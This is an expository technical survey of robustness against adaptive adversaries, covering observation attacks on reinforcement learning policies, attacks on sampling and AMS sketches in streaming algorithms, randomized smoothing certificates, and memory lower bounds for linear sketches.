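# Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Policies and Streaming Algorithms Against Adaptive Adversaries

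## What it means for an adversary to adapt

In computer science, an adversary is an imagined opponent that picks an algorithm's inputs to make it fail. An algorithm is robust if it still works against every adversary of a stated strength. A non-adaptive adversary fixes its whole sequence of inputs before the algorithm starts, while an adaptive adversary picks each input after seeing how the algorithm responded to earlier ones. The distinction matters for systems that act repeatedly, and two fields have studied it: reinforcement learning, where the system controls something such as a robot or a player in a video game, and streaming algorithms, where the system keeps up-to-date statistics on more data than it can store.

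### Policies and observation attacks

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each step $t$, the environment is in some state $s_t$. In the Atari game Pong, for example, the state is the position and motion of the ball and the two paddles. The agent gets an observation $o_t$ of the state (the pixels on the screen), chooses an action $a_t$ (up, down, stay) and receives a numerical reward $R_t$ (a point won or lost). The action influences the next state. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy $\pi$. It is usually a neural network, and it may choose among actions at random. One complete run of the task is an episode, and the total reward is the sum of the rewards in it.

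Someone with no access to training can still attack a trained policy by altering its observations. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from GPS readings. If an attacker shifts the readings, the car may hit a wall. In an observation attack like this one, the true state stays the same and only the agent's observation of it changes.

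Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, write the attack as a minimisation problem:

$$\min_{\epsilon_1,\epsilon_2,\dots}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sqrt{\sum_t \|\epsilon_t\|_2^2}\ \le B,\qquad\text{where } a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid o_t+\epsilon_t).$$

Here $\epsilon_t$ is the vector that the adversary adds to the observation at step $t$, and $\|\epsilon_t\|_2$ is its Euclidean length. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less unless $\gamma=1$, in which case the sum is the total reward. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over any randomness in the environment and the policy. The perturbation budget $B$ covers the whole episode. With $B=1$ and 100 steps, the adversary can shift every observation by 0.1, since $\sqrt{100\times 0.1^2}=1$, or shift a single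 observation by 1. In Pong the second plan is probably better, because what the agent does while the ball is far away hardly matters.

Many attacks work under a per-step limit instead. Zhang and colleagues give each state a set of permitted false observations, and *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) caps the change to each coordinate at every step. Under such a limit, nothing the adversary does now reduces what it may do later, so it doesn't need to track its past changes, and Zhang and colleagues assume an adversary that looks only at the current state. An adversary with an episode budget has to remember how much of it has been used. The two kinds of limit are also hard to compare numerically, because a per-step cap of $c$ in Euclidean length allows a combined size of $c\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, which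 grows with the length of the episode.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that perturbations compound along a trajectory. Attacks on an image classifier, for example, don't have this complication. In a paddle game, a wrong move leaves the paddle in the wrong place for the next ball, even if the adversary doesn't interfere again.

### Streams and sketches

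A streaming algorithm reads its data once, item by item, using far less memory than it would take to store the data. Typical data sources are internet routers, traffic logs and financial transaction feeds. *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues, 2020) defines a stream as a sequence of updates $(a_t,\Delta_t)$, each of which changes the count of item $a_t$ by $\Delta_t$. The list of current counts is the frequency vector $f$. Every $\Delta_t$ is positive in an insertion-only stream, but it can also be negative in an insertion-deletion, or "turnstile", stream.

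The algorithm must answer a question about $f$ after every update. The standard test question is the second moment, $F_2=\sum_i f_i^2$, which is the sum of the squared counts. In the five-item stream a, b, a, c, a, the counts are 3, 1 and 1, so $F_2=9+1+1=11$. Five different items would give $F_2=5$, and five copies of the same item would give $F_2=25$. The second moment therefore measures how lopsided the counts are, and databases use it to predict the size of certain joins. If a sixth update deletes one a, the counts become 2, 1 and 1, and $F_2$ drops to 6.

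Counting like this takes one counter per distinct item, which is more memory than a streaming algorithm has, so the algorithm keeps a small summary called a sketch. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) describes the classic sketch for $F_2$, the AMS sketch, named after Alon, Matias and Szegedy. The algorithm assigns each possible item a random sign, $+1$ or $-1$, and keeps one counter. It adds an item's sign to the counter when the item arrives and subtracts the sign when the item is deleted. Its estimate of $F_2$ is the square of the counter. If a, b and c have the signs $+,-,+$, the five-item stream leaves the counter at $3-1+1=3$ and the estimate is 9. Over all eight sign patterns, the counter is $\pm5$, $\pm3$, $\pm3$ or $\pm1$, and the squares 25, 9, 9 and 1 average exactly 11, the true $F_2$. Because a single estimate is often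 wrong even though it is right on average, the full version averages the estimates from many independent counters, on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ of them for a relative error of $\varepsilon$. The counters together equal a fixed matrix of signs times the vector $f$, and a sketch of that form is called a linear sketch.

The signs must stay the same throughout the stream, because otherwise the counter would be meaningless. The design also needs randomness. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues note that any deterministic algorithm that approximates $F_2$ needs memory proportional to the number of possible items, even if the stream only adds items.

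### The game

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues define robustness through a game between the algorithm and an adversary. In each round:

1. The adversary chooses an update, which may depend on all earlier updates and all earlier answers.
2. The algorithm processes the update, using its random choices, and publishes its current answer.
3. The adversary records the answer and moves on to the next round.

The adversary wins if a single answer, at any point in the stream, falls outside the permitted error.

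An observation attack follows the same rounds. The adversary perturbs the observation, the policy acts, and the adversary sees the action and the resulting state before choosing the next perturbation. A stream adversary chooses the entire input, which the algorithm only has to describe correctly, and it aims to cause a single error. An observation adversary can only perturb the observations that the environment supplies, within a budget, and it aims to lower the policy's average return.

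The traditional guarantee for a randomized streaming algorithm is that, for every fixed stream $u$, the algorithm errs on $u$ with probability at most $\delta$ over its random choices $r$. The stream can be the worst possible one, but it must be chosen before the algorithm draws $r$. In the game, each update depends on earlier answers, which depend on $r$, so the stream is no longer fixed in advance and the guarantee doesn't apply. Some well-known algorithms, including the AMS sketch, do lose their promised accuracy in this setting.

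Adapting gives an adversary no advantage against a deterministic streaming algorithm. The adversary can predict every answer in advance, so an algorithm that is correct on every fixed stream is also correct against an adaptive adversary. This guarantee does not carry over to deterministic policies, because the environment may be random. An adversary that observes a random outcome, such as which way a ball bounced, learns something it could not have planned for.

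### Two meanings of "adaptive"

The machine-learning security literature uses "adaptive" in a different sense. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), an adaptive attack is one designed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) uses "adaptive adversary" in this sense too. The attacker adapts to the defence while designing the attack, and the attack itself may be one altered image, with no sequence of rounds. "Tailored attack" is a clearer name for it, and leaves "adaptive adversary" free for the player in the game.

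An attacker that reacts during a run doesn't necessarily know the defence, and vice versa. The attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* reacts during the run, reading the current observation at every control step and computing a new perturbation. But its only information is a set of prerecorded demonstrations of the task, which it uses to build a stand-in for the victim. A tailored attack on an image classifier can use complete knowledge of the defence, but has no run to react to.

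An adversary can adapt by reacting at every step of the game or by studying the algorithm beforehand. The distinction matters little for proofs, because a theorem that holds against every strategy in the game also holds against strategies designed with knowledge of the algorithm. It does matter for experiments, because an attack that reacts at every step can still be badly suited to the defence it faces.

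### What the adversary may know

The weakest adversary in common use sees only outputs, which is called the "black-box" setting. In streaming, the outputs are the published answers. In reinforcement learning, the term is looser. For example, the attacker in *SEBA* (2025) sees states, actions and rewards, but not the policy's gradients or parameters.

A stronger adversary knows the algorithm but not its random choices. Security engineers treat this as the minimum sensible assumption, following Kerckhoffs' principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its workings secret. Carlini and colleagues allow the defender a secret if it is easy to replace and cannot be extracted by querying the system. Fresh random noise for each input meets these conditions, but a single random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can subtract the expected output from the observed one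 to recover the vector. The signs of the AMS sketch seem to resemble that fixed vector, since the algorithm draws them once and every answer depends on them.

A stronger adversary also learns the past random choices, but not the future ones. Kumar and colleagues assume such an adversary. Their defence, policy smoothing, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each observation. In their formal model, the adversary's next perturbation may depend on the sum of perturbation and noise at every earlier step. Since the adversary knows its own perturbations, it can subtract them to recover the past noise, but it does not know the noise for the next step.

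The strongest adversary sees the algorithm's full internal state. *The White-Box Adversarial Data Stream Model* (Ajtai, Braverman et al., 2022) lets it inspect the algorithm's memory and all the random bits used so far at the end of every round. Against the AMS sketch, the adversary can therefore read the random signs from the start and does not need to infer them. The algorithm can still draw new random bits after the adversary has committed to its update. If it could not, randomness would not help, because the adversary could compute every answer in advance.

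Papers also differ in how much computing power they allow the adversary. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues mostly allow unlimited computation, whereas several algorithms by Ajtai and colleagues are safe only if the adversary cannot solve certain cryptographic problems.

### Feedback without an enemy

An adaptive adversary need not be malicious. Woodruff and Zhou describe a viewer of a film service who hides some suggestions and picks others. The service updates its recommendations and the viewer responds to the new list, so the data come to depend on the system's earlier outputs, including its random choices. The same loop occurs in numerical optimisation when one step's answer determines the next step's query, as in stochastic gradient descent. Even an adversary with the strongest kind of knowledge, that of the algorithm's internal state, can arise without malice. Ajtai and colleagues imagine a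 central server that sends parts of its internal state to remote users to save on communication, after which the users' data may depend on that state.

An algorithm that withstands every adversary also withstands these loops. But an attack that makes a sketch fail proves only that some sequence of reactions is harmful, and an ordinary film viewer may never produce anything like that sequence. Worst-case theorems leave open the empirical question of how often everyday feedback does damage.

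### Proofs, certificates and attacks

A counterexample is an explicit strategy that defeats a particular algorithm, and it proves only that algorithm vulnerable. An impossibility proof covers a whole class of algorithms, such as all linear sketches below a certain size. Its practical importance depends on how many of the algorithms in use belong to that class, and algorithms of a different type may not be subject to it. A proven construction is an algorithm that no adversary in the stated model can beat. The proof may no longer apply if the model changes, for example if the adversary can see the algorithm's internal state.

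Those are the staples of the streaming side. Work on policies relies more on numbers for one trained agent. Let $V(B)$ be the lowest expected total reward that any adversary with budget $B$ can force on a given policy. For small problems one can compute such a worst case exactly, but for a neural network playing a video game it is normally out of reach, and research closes in on it from both sides:

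$$\text{certificate}\ \le\ V(B)\ \le\ \text{expected reward under any attack tried}.$$

A certificate is a proven lower bound on an agent's score under attack. It covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided they stay within the budget and the model, but it may be far too pessimistic. If it is calculated from sampled episodes, it holds with a stated level of confidence. An attack experiment gives an upper bound on the agent's worst-case score. Suppose an agent scores 20 undisturbed, the best known attack lowers its score to 15, and its certificate is 4. Its worst-case score is then between 4 and 15, and the experiment alone cannot raise the lower bound.

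A successful attack is therefore strong evidence that a system is vulnerable, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that it is robust. Passing random tests is even weaker evidence. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion. Deliberate attacks are better at finding failures, but they can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. For example, a defence may scramble the gradients that guide the attacker's search without removing the harmful inputs. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) got past all thirteen published defences it tested, nearly all of which had withstood tailored attacks by their own designers. The successful attacks required no new techniques and were consistently simpler than the ones that had failed.

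## Counterexamples: guarantees that hold for fixed inputs and fail under adaptation

Four small examples show where proofs rely on the input being fixed before the defender draws its random numbers, and what an adversary gains when it can react.

### Random sampling

The simplest summary of a stream is a random sample. Bernoulli sampling keeps each arriving item independently with probability $p$. On a fixed stream of numbers, a large enough sample has nearly the same median and other quantiles as the whole stream.

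Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, give an attack that ruins such a sample. The adversary only has to see whether the sampler kept the last item. If it did, the next number is larger, and if it didn't, the next number is smaller. Each number is the midpoint of the range that remains. Here is one run of eight rounds, starting from the range 0 to 256:

| Round | Remaining range | Number sent | Kept? |
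|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–256 | 128 | no |
| 2 | 0–128 | 64 | yes |
| 3 | 64–128 | 96 | no |
| 4 | 64–96 | 80 | no |
| 5 | 64–80 | 72 | yes |
| 6 | 72–80 | 76 | no |
| 7 | 72–76 | 74 | yes |
| 8 | 74–76 | 75 | no |

The sample is 64, 72 and 74, the three smallest of the eight numbers in the stream. Its median, 72, is the second smallest of the eight. Every sampled number is at most 74, but only three eighths of the stream's numbers are. Other coin tosses would have produced other numbers, but every sampled number would still be smaller than every rejected one.

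Reservoir sampling, which maintains a sample of exactly $k$ items, does only slightly better. It keeps the first $k$ items, then admits the $i$-th item with probability $k/i$, replacing a random item in the sample. Under the attack, every item the algorithm ever admits is smaller than every item it rejects. With $k=100$ and a million items, it admits about 1,020, so the whole final sample comes from roughly the lowest 0.1% of the stream.

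The usual proof for fixed streams picks a threshold, say 74, and counts the kept items at or below it. This count is a sum of independent coin tosses, so the Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for such sums, shows that it is rarely far from its average. Dogariu and Yu (2023), in *Robust Streaming, Sampling, and a Perspective on Online Learning*, identify the use of this bound as the step that fails under adaptation. Once the adversary has seen the sample, whether the next item is at or below 74 depends on earlier tosses.

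A weaker property still holds, because the sampler tosses each coin after the item arrives. In a stream of $n$ items, an item below the threshold adds $1/n$ to the true fraction of items there. With probability $p$ it also adds $1/(np)$ to the sampler's estimate of that fraction. The two changes are equal on average, whatever the adversary sends, so the expected change in the error is always zero. This makes the error a martingale, and concentration inequalities exist for martingales. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev use these inequalities to show that, for a single threshold fixed in advance, a sample of ordinary size remains accurate even against an adaptive adversary.

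But the coin tosses determine which threshold exposes the bad sample, here 74, so the proof has to cover every threshold at once. This is not much harder for a fixed stream of eight numbers, since thresholds can split them in only nine ways. An adaptive adversary does not fix its eight numbers in advance, so any threshold in the range might matter.

The required sample sizes reflect this. Let $\mathcal R$ be the family of sets whose share of the stream the sample must reproduce to within $\varepsilon$, with failure probability at most $\delta$. For a fixed stream, the sample size is proportional to $(d+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of $\mathcal R$. This is the largest number of points that sets in $\mathcal R$ can split in every possible way, and for thresholds it is 1. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that reservoir sampling withstands every adaptive adversary if

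$$k\ \ge\ \frac{2\,\big(\ln|\mathcal R|+\ln(2/\delta)\big)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The logarithm of the number of sets has replaced the VC dimension. For 32-bit numbers there are $2^{32}$ thresholds, and with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$ the formula gives a sample size of about 5,200 items. For 64-bit numbers it gives about 9,600. The sample size does not depend on the stream length $n$ if the sample only has to be accurate at the end. If it must be accurate at every moment, the formula includes a term of order $\ln\ln n$, which is tiny.

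Some increase is unavoidable, because Ben-Eliezer and Yogev exhibit threshold families for which reservoir sampling fails whenever $k$ is below a constant times $\ln|\mathcal R|/\ln n$. Woodruff and Zhou report that later work identified the Littlestone dimension, from the theory of online learning, as the quantity that determines the size of this increase. It is the depth of the largest complete decision tree in which, for every path, some set in $\mathcal R$ fits the yes-or-no answers. The eight rounds above follow one path down such a tree. Each number is a question answered by "kept" or "rejected", and for every sequence of answers some threshold separates the kept numbers from the rejected ones. Thresholds therefore have a large Littlestone dimension even though their VC dimension is 1.

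The attack is hardly practical. Halving a range $n$ times takes about $2^n$ distinct numbers, so storing one item would take about as many bits as the stream has items. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev therefore call it "theoretical only". They also give a version that needs fewer distinct numbers. Since the sampler rejects most items, the adversary sends numbers near the top of the remaining range, so that each rejection uses up very little of it. Their proof for this version still needs at least $n^{6\ln n}$ distinct numbers, so a stream of a million items would need numbers about 500 digits long. On 32-bit data, the halving adversary exhausts the range after 32 rounds. Random sampling is therefore still fairly robust to this kind of attack, though it needs a moderately larger sample.

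### The F2 sketch

The AMS sketch fares much worse. Write $s_i$ for the random sign of item $i$ and $f_i$ for its count. Multiplying out the square of the counter shows why the estimate is right on average for a fixed stream:

$$\Big(\sum_i s_if_i\Big)^2=\sum_i f_i^2+\sum_{i\neq j}s_is_jf_if_j.$$

The first sum is the true $F_2$. The second is the error, and it averages to zero because $s_is_j$ is $+1$ as often as $-1$. This average is over the signs, with the counts held fixed. If the counts depend on the signs, the error may not average to zero.

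In an insertion-deletion stream with $n=1{,}000$ possible items, the adversary inserts item 1 and leaves it there. It then inserts item 2, which makes the counter $s_1+s_2$. The published estimate is 4 if the two signs agree and 0 if they don't. The adversary deletes item 2 and repeats the test with each item from 3 to 1,000. It now knows which items share item 1's sign. It can't tell whether that sign is plus or minus, but this doesn't matter because the estimate is the square of the counter.

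Finally, the adversary inserts one copy of each remaining item that agrees with item 1 and deletes one copy of each item that disagrees, leaving it with a count of $-1$. The vector of counts is now $s$ or $-s$, so each of the $1{,}000\times 999=999{,}000$ terms $s_is_jf_if_j$ in the error equals 1. The true $F_2$ is 1,000, but the sketch returns 1,000,000, which is $n^2$. The attack takes 2,998 updates.

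A one-counter sketch is unreliable even without an adversary (its estimate for each pair is 0 or 4, where the true value is 2), but chance alone is extremely unlikely to produce an error as large as the adversary's. On a fixed vector of a thousand counts, each $+1$ or $-1$, the estimate reaches a million only if the random signs all match the counts or all oppose them, which happens with probability $2^{-999}$. The attack also works without negative counts. If the adversary finishes by inserting only the items whose signs agree with item 1's, of which there are about 500, the estimate is about 250,000, while the true value is about 500.

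Averaging $t$ counters reduces the typical relative error on a fixed stream to at most about $\sqrt{2/t}$, or 4.5% for $t=1{,}000$. A query on a pair of items now reveals only the proportion of counters in which their signs agree, so the adversary can't read the signs directly. Woodruff and Zhou sketch an adversary that works without knowing the signs. It tries one item at a time and keeps it only if the estimate rises enough. The items it keeps are those whose signs reinforce what is already in the counters. They argue informally that the estimate grows to the order of $n^{1.5}$ while the true $F_2$ is at most $n$.

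Ben-Eliezer and colleagues prove a similar result for a stream that only adds items. Their adversary pushes the estimate down. It begins with a large block of copies of item 1, on the order of $\sqrt t$ of them, and then introduces new items one at a time:

1. It inserts one copy of a new item and looks at the change in the estimate.
2. If the estimate rose by more than 1, it moves on to the next item.
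3. If the estimate rose by less than 1, or fell, it inserts a second copy. If the rise was exactly 1, it tosses a coin to decide.

One copy of a new item raises the true $F_2$ by 1, and two copies raise it by 4. The estimate changes by $1+2X$ for one copy and $4+4X$ for two, where $X$ measures how well the item's signs line up with the current counters. $X$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The adversary adds a second copy only when $X$ is negative, which enlarges the errors that pull the estimate down. On average, each new item adds 2.5 to the true $F_2$ but only $2.5-|X|$ to the estimate. The initial block makes the counters large, so $|X|$ is typically well above 2.5 and the estimate falls while the true $F_2$ rises.

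Ben-Eliezer and colleagues show that, with probability at least 9/10, the estimate drops below half the true value within a number of updates proportional to $t$. Their proof uses a constant of more than 40,000 new items per counter, but the average drift suggests that far fewer would be enough. With 1,000 counters and 316 initial copies, that drift brings the estimate down to half the true value after roughly 8,600 new items, when the true $F_2$ is about 121,000. On a fixed stream, the same sketch would typically have been within 5% of the true value.

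More counters therefore delay the attack without preventing it. Doubling the memory at most doubles the number of updates within which the attack is proven to succeed, so a defender relying on more counters would need memory that grows with the length of the stream. This attack applies to only one design, so showing that no other linear sketch could resist such attacks would require an impossibility proof.

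### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing protects a classifier by adding random noise to its input. The smoothed classifier runs the original on many noisy copies of an image, say, and returns the most frequent answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, analysed the case of Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. Suppose the original classifier gives a certain answer with probability at least $p$ on noisy copies of the clean input. If an adversary then moves the input by a Euclidean distance of at most $B$, the probability of that answer is still at least

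$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $x$. With $p=0.9$ and $B=\sigma$, for example, it is at least $\Phi(1.28-1)\approx 0.61$. The answer keeps more than half the votes, and therefore wins, for every perturbation shorter than $1.28\,\sigma$.

The formula makes no assumptions about the classifier, so the proof has to find the worst classifier possible. It does this with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of statistical tests. Consider all regions of input space that have probability $p$ under the clean noise distribution. According to the lemma, the region that loses the most probability under attack consists of the points where the ratio of the attacked density to the clean density is below some cut-off. For a fixed perturbation $\epsilon$, the attacked distribution is the clean one moved by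 $\epsilon$. If $z$ is the noisy input minus the clean input, the logarithm of the ratio is

$$\frac{2\,\epsilon\cdot z-\|\epsilon\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

This is linear in $z$, so the worst region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The region's probability depends only on the distance from the centre of the Gaussian to the boundary, which gives the formula.

The formula's proof doesn't carry over to a policy, even if all the observations of an episode are treated as one long input. Kumar and colleagues show why with a two-step example. The agent's action reveals something about the noisy observation it has just received, and the adversary can use that information when it chooses the next perturbation.

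Suppose both true observations are 0, $\sigma=1$, and $B=1$. The agent sees $z_1$, moves right if it is positive and left if it is negative, and then sees $z_2$. The adversary leaves the first observation unchanged, then adds $+1$ to the second if the agent moved right and $-1$ if it moved left.

Without the adversary, $(z_1,z_2)$ is a round Gaussian cloud centred on the origin. The attack moves the right half of the cloud up by 1 and the left half down by 1. This leaves the mean at the origin but raises the variance of $z_2$ from 1 to 2 and its correlation with $z_1$ from 0 to about 0.56. The attacked distribution is therefore not a shifted copy of the clean one, since a shift that preserved the mean would change nothing. The density ratio depends on $z_2$ when $z_1$ is positive and on $-z_2$ when $z_1$ is negative, so the boundary of the worst region has a jump, and the calculation for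 a flat boundary no longer applies.

Reacting also helps the adversary in practice. Suppose the agent fails if its second observation lies more than 1.28 in the direction it has just moved. Without perturbations, it succeeds 90% of the time. The best pair of perturbations fixed in advance reduces this to about 76%, while the reacting adversary, with the same total budget, reduces it to 61%.

That 61% is the value the formula for fixed inputs gives for $p=0.9$ and $B=\sigma$. The adaptive adversary in this example invalidates the proof but does not violate the bound. Later in the same paper, Kumar and colleagues prove that no adaptive adversary can violate it, using an argument that does not need a shifted Gaussian. The AMS sketch differs because its reported numbers were wrong.

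### Certificates for single steps

Another way to protect a policy is to certify each action separately, by proving at each step of a clean run that no permitted perturbation can change the agent's action. If this succeeds at every step, the attacked run is identical to the clean run and earns the same total reward, apart from any randomness in the environment.

The argument fails if even one step is not certified. Suppose the adversary might be able to change "up" to "stay" at one step of a Pong game. The paddle may then be slightly lower than in the clean run, and the agent will see screens that never appeared in that run. The certificates for later steps cover only the clean run's screens, so they no longer apply. Kumar and colleagues note that one such failure can make the guarantee on total reward vacuous or impractical to compute.

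Recovering a guarantee takes a lot of computation because the possible trajectories branch. One has to follow both possible actions, certify the states that each leads to, and branch again wherever certification fails. With two possible actions per step, three uncertified steps give 8 trajectories and 20 give $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$. With three possible actions per step, 20 uncertified steps give about 3.5 billion. A random environment adds more branches.

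Certifying every step is also hard. A single point of Pong lasts around 100 steps in the version that Kumar and colleagues tested. If each step independently had a 99% chance of being certified, only about 37% of 100-step points would be certified throughout. Many of the uncertified steps would be harmless because the ball is far away, but a certificate for a single action can't account for this because it doesn't measure what the action is worth.

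An adaptive adversary can save its budget for the steps where a wrong action does the most harm. With the same budget of $B=1$ over 100 steps, suppose that changing the agent's action takes a perturbation of length 0.25. Spreading the budget evenly allows a shift of only 0.1 at every step, which changes no action, but concentrating it can change 16 actions, since $16\times 0.25^2=1$. The adversary will choose steps when the ball is nearing the paddle. Kumar and colleagues designed a similar test attack, which perturbs an observation only when, by the agent's own estimates, the wrong action would reduce future reward by enough.

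Reacting matters here because the adversary may not know beforehand which step will decide the point. Suppose a single step decides it, and that step is equally likely to be any of the 100. An adversary that must fix its plan in advance can cover 16 steps, so it has a 16% chance of including the right one. An adversary that watches the game can wait for the ball and change one action, which succeeds every time and uses only a sixteenth of its squared budget.

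A step-by-step certificate against such an adversary must assume that the whole budget could fall on any one step. Each action then has to withstand a perturbation of length 1, ten times the even share of 0.1. If the defender smooths each decision with noise of $\sigma=0.5$, the formula for fixed inputs requires the agent to choose the action on about 58% of noisy copies to withstand a perturbation of 0.1, and on about 98% to withstand a perturbation of 1. Because the higher threshold applies at every step, including those where the action hardly matters, the certificate may guarantee much less robustness than the policy actually has.

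### Lost independence and compounding errors

In the first three examples, the defender's random choices stop being independent of its inputs. Each reply reveals something about those choices, such as whether the sampler kept an item or which way the agent moved, and the adversary uses this to choose the next input. Fresh randomness does not always prevent the problem. The AMS sketch is vulnerable because it draws its signs once and reuses them. The sampler tosses a new coin for every item, but it still ends up with the smallest numbers because its sample depends on the earlier tosses.

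Step-by-step certificates fail for a different reason. Errors compound along a run, so the certificates would fail even if nothing were random. In an attack on a policy, the two problems can reinforce each other, as when an adversary uses the agent's past moves to decide which step to disturb.

None of the four examples rules out a defence by other means. Two already have remedies, a larger sample for one and a new proof of the same formula for the other. An algorithm that keeps an exact count of every item computes $F_2$ correctly whatever the adversary does, so the open question is how much memory robustness requires. When a chain of single-step certificates fails, it may still be possible to certify the total reward directly.

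## Proofs of what cannot be done cheaply

A lower bound is a proof that every algorithm in a class needs at least a certain amount of some resource. The resource is memory for streaming algorithms and, for policies, the computing time needed to find the best defence.

### Why every small linear sketch fails

A linear sketch with fewer rows than there are possible items gives some very different inputs the same summary. For example, a one-counter AMS sketch with the signs $+,-,+$ for a, b and c ends at 0 after a thousand copies of a and a thousand copies of b, just as it does after an empty stream. No method of reading the counter can distinguish these two streams, even though the true $F_2$ is 2,000,000 for the first and 0 for the second.

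The inputs whose sketch is all zeros form the kernel of the matrix. With $r$ rows and $n$ possible items, the kernel has at least $n-r$ dimensions. A fixed input is very unlikely to lie near the kernel of a well-chosen random matrix, which is why linear sketches work on fixed streams. An adversary that knows the matrix can pick an input from the kernel.

Hardt and Woodruff (2012), in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, proved that the published answers reveal enough information to do this. Their theorem concerns a very easy task. Given a vector of $n$ real numbers, the algorithm must answer "small" if the vector's Euclidean length is at most 1 and "large" if it is at least $B$. Either answer is acceptable in between. For every linear sketch with $r \le n-O(\log(nB))$ rows, their attack uses a number of queries polynomial in $r$ and $B$ and, with high probability, finds a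 distribution of inputs on which the sketch errs with constant probability. (The notation $O(\cdot)$ leaves out constant factors.) Since $n$ rows are enough to store the input exactly, a robust linear sketch can save almost no space.

The attack reconstructs the row space, which is the set of all weighted sums of the matrix's rows. The kernel consists of everything orthogonal to it, so learning one reveals the other. Each round of the attack has four steps:

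1. The adversary sends many random vectors with independent Gaussian entries. The sketch reveals only a vector's projection onto the row space, and by symmetry only the length of that projection says anything about the size of the input.
2. It keeps the vectors that the algorithm called "large". These have slightly longer projections than average, because a long projection is the algorithm's only evidence of a large input.
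3. It computes the direction in which the kept vectors are most spread out. This direction lies almost entirely inside the row space.
4. It restricts the next round to vectors orthogonal to the directions already found, with a little extra noise to mask the errors in them.

Suppose the sketch has a single row of length 1, and the algorithm answers "large" whenever its one measurement exceeds 1 in absolute value. If the adversary sends standard Gaussian vectors, the average squared measurement among those called "large" is about 2.5. The average square stays at 1 in every direction orthogonal to the row, so the difference reveals the row's direction. Now suppose the sketch has 100 rows, and the algorithm answers "large" when the squared length of the projection onto the row space is above its median. Among the vectors called "large", the average square is only about 11% higher in each direction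 of the row space, so the adversary needs more queries to detect the excess.

Making its answers less informative doesn't protect the algorithm, because answers that don't depend on the length of the projection are wrong too often. The adversary also varies the size of its inputs, and Hardt and Woodruff prove that at some size between small and large, correct answers must produce a detectable excess. Each round removes one dimension from the unknown part of the row space. Once only a constant number of unknown dimensions remain, the algorithm is in effect using a tiny sketch, and a non-adaptive attack is enough to make it fail.

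Unlimited computing power does not help the defender, because the theorem holds for any rule that turns the sketch into an answer. Cryptography does not help either, because the attack runs in polynomial time.

### From real numbers to streams

However, the theorem requires inputs with real-valued entries, while a stream consists of whole-number counts. A single row can store all the counts when they are whole numbers. For example, multiplying the counts 3, 1 and 1 by the row $(1,10,100)$ gives $3+10+100=113$, from which all three counts can be read off as long as none exceeds 9. The stored number has as many digits as there are items, so a bound on the number of rows does not bound memory unless the entries in those rows are also limited in size.

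*Lifting Linear Sketches* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) closed this gap. It considers sketches whose entries are whole numbers bounded by a polynomial in $n$, applied to streams with the same kind of bound. For any factor $B$ and any such sketch with $r$ rows, where $r$ can be as large as $n-o(n)$ and $o(n)$ grows more slowly than $n$, the paper's attack finds a vector of whole numbers whose length the sketch fails to estimate within a factor of $B$. The attack takes a number of queries polynomial in $r\log n$, and an adversary can carry it out with ordinary insertions and deletions.

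Rounding a Gaussian vector to whole numbers destroys the symmetry on which the original attack relies. Gribelyuk and colleagues instead draw inputs from a discrete Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution over whole-number vectors. The resulting sketch can still look irregular if the kernel of the sketch matrix contains too few short whole-number vectors, so they add rows to the matrix until the remaining kernel has enough of them. Extra rows can only help the algorithm, so an attack that defeats the enlarged sketch also defeats the original sketch. The sketch of a discrete Gaussian is then almost indistinguishable from that of a continuous one, apart from small noise that the algorithm could have rounded away itself, so the original attack works.

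The 2025 result covers the $L_p$ norms, which are the $p$-th roots of the frequency moments $F_p=\sum_i|f_i|^p$, for every fixed $p>1$. Counting the distinct items that remain in a stream requires a different argument. *A Strong Separation for Adversarially Robust $\ell_0$ Estimation for Linear Sketches* (2024) handles that problem with fingerprinting, a technique from research on tracing leaked copies. Gribelyuk and colleagues summarise the result as showing that no robust whole-number sketch can work with $n^{o(1)}$ memory, so the memory must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of $n$.

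With a million possible items and a permitted error of 10%, an AMS sketch needs on the order of 100 counters on a fixed stream, but a linear sketch that withstands every adaptive adversary needs nearly a million.

*Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) refuted the conjecture that robustness on these streams requires memory proportional to $n$. It used non-linear algorithms that draw fresh random numbers during the stream. A linear sketch draws all its randomness at the start, so an adversary has the whole stream to work it out. The memory requirement had long looked like a limit on all algorithms for insertion-deletion streams, because every known algorithm for sufficiently long streams of this kind was a linear sketch, and several theorems showed that, under certain conditions, the best algorithm for fixed streams always is one.

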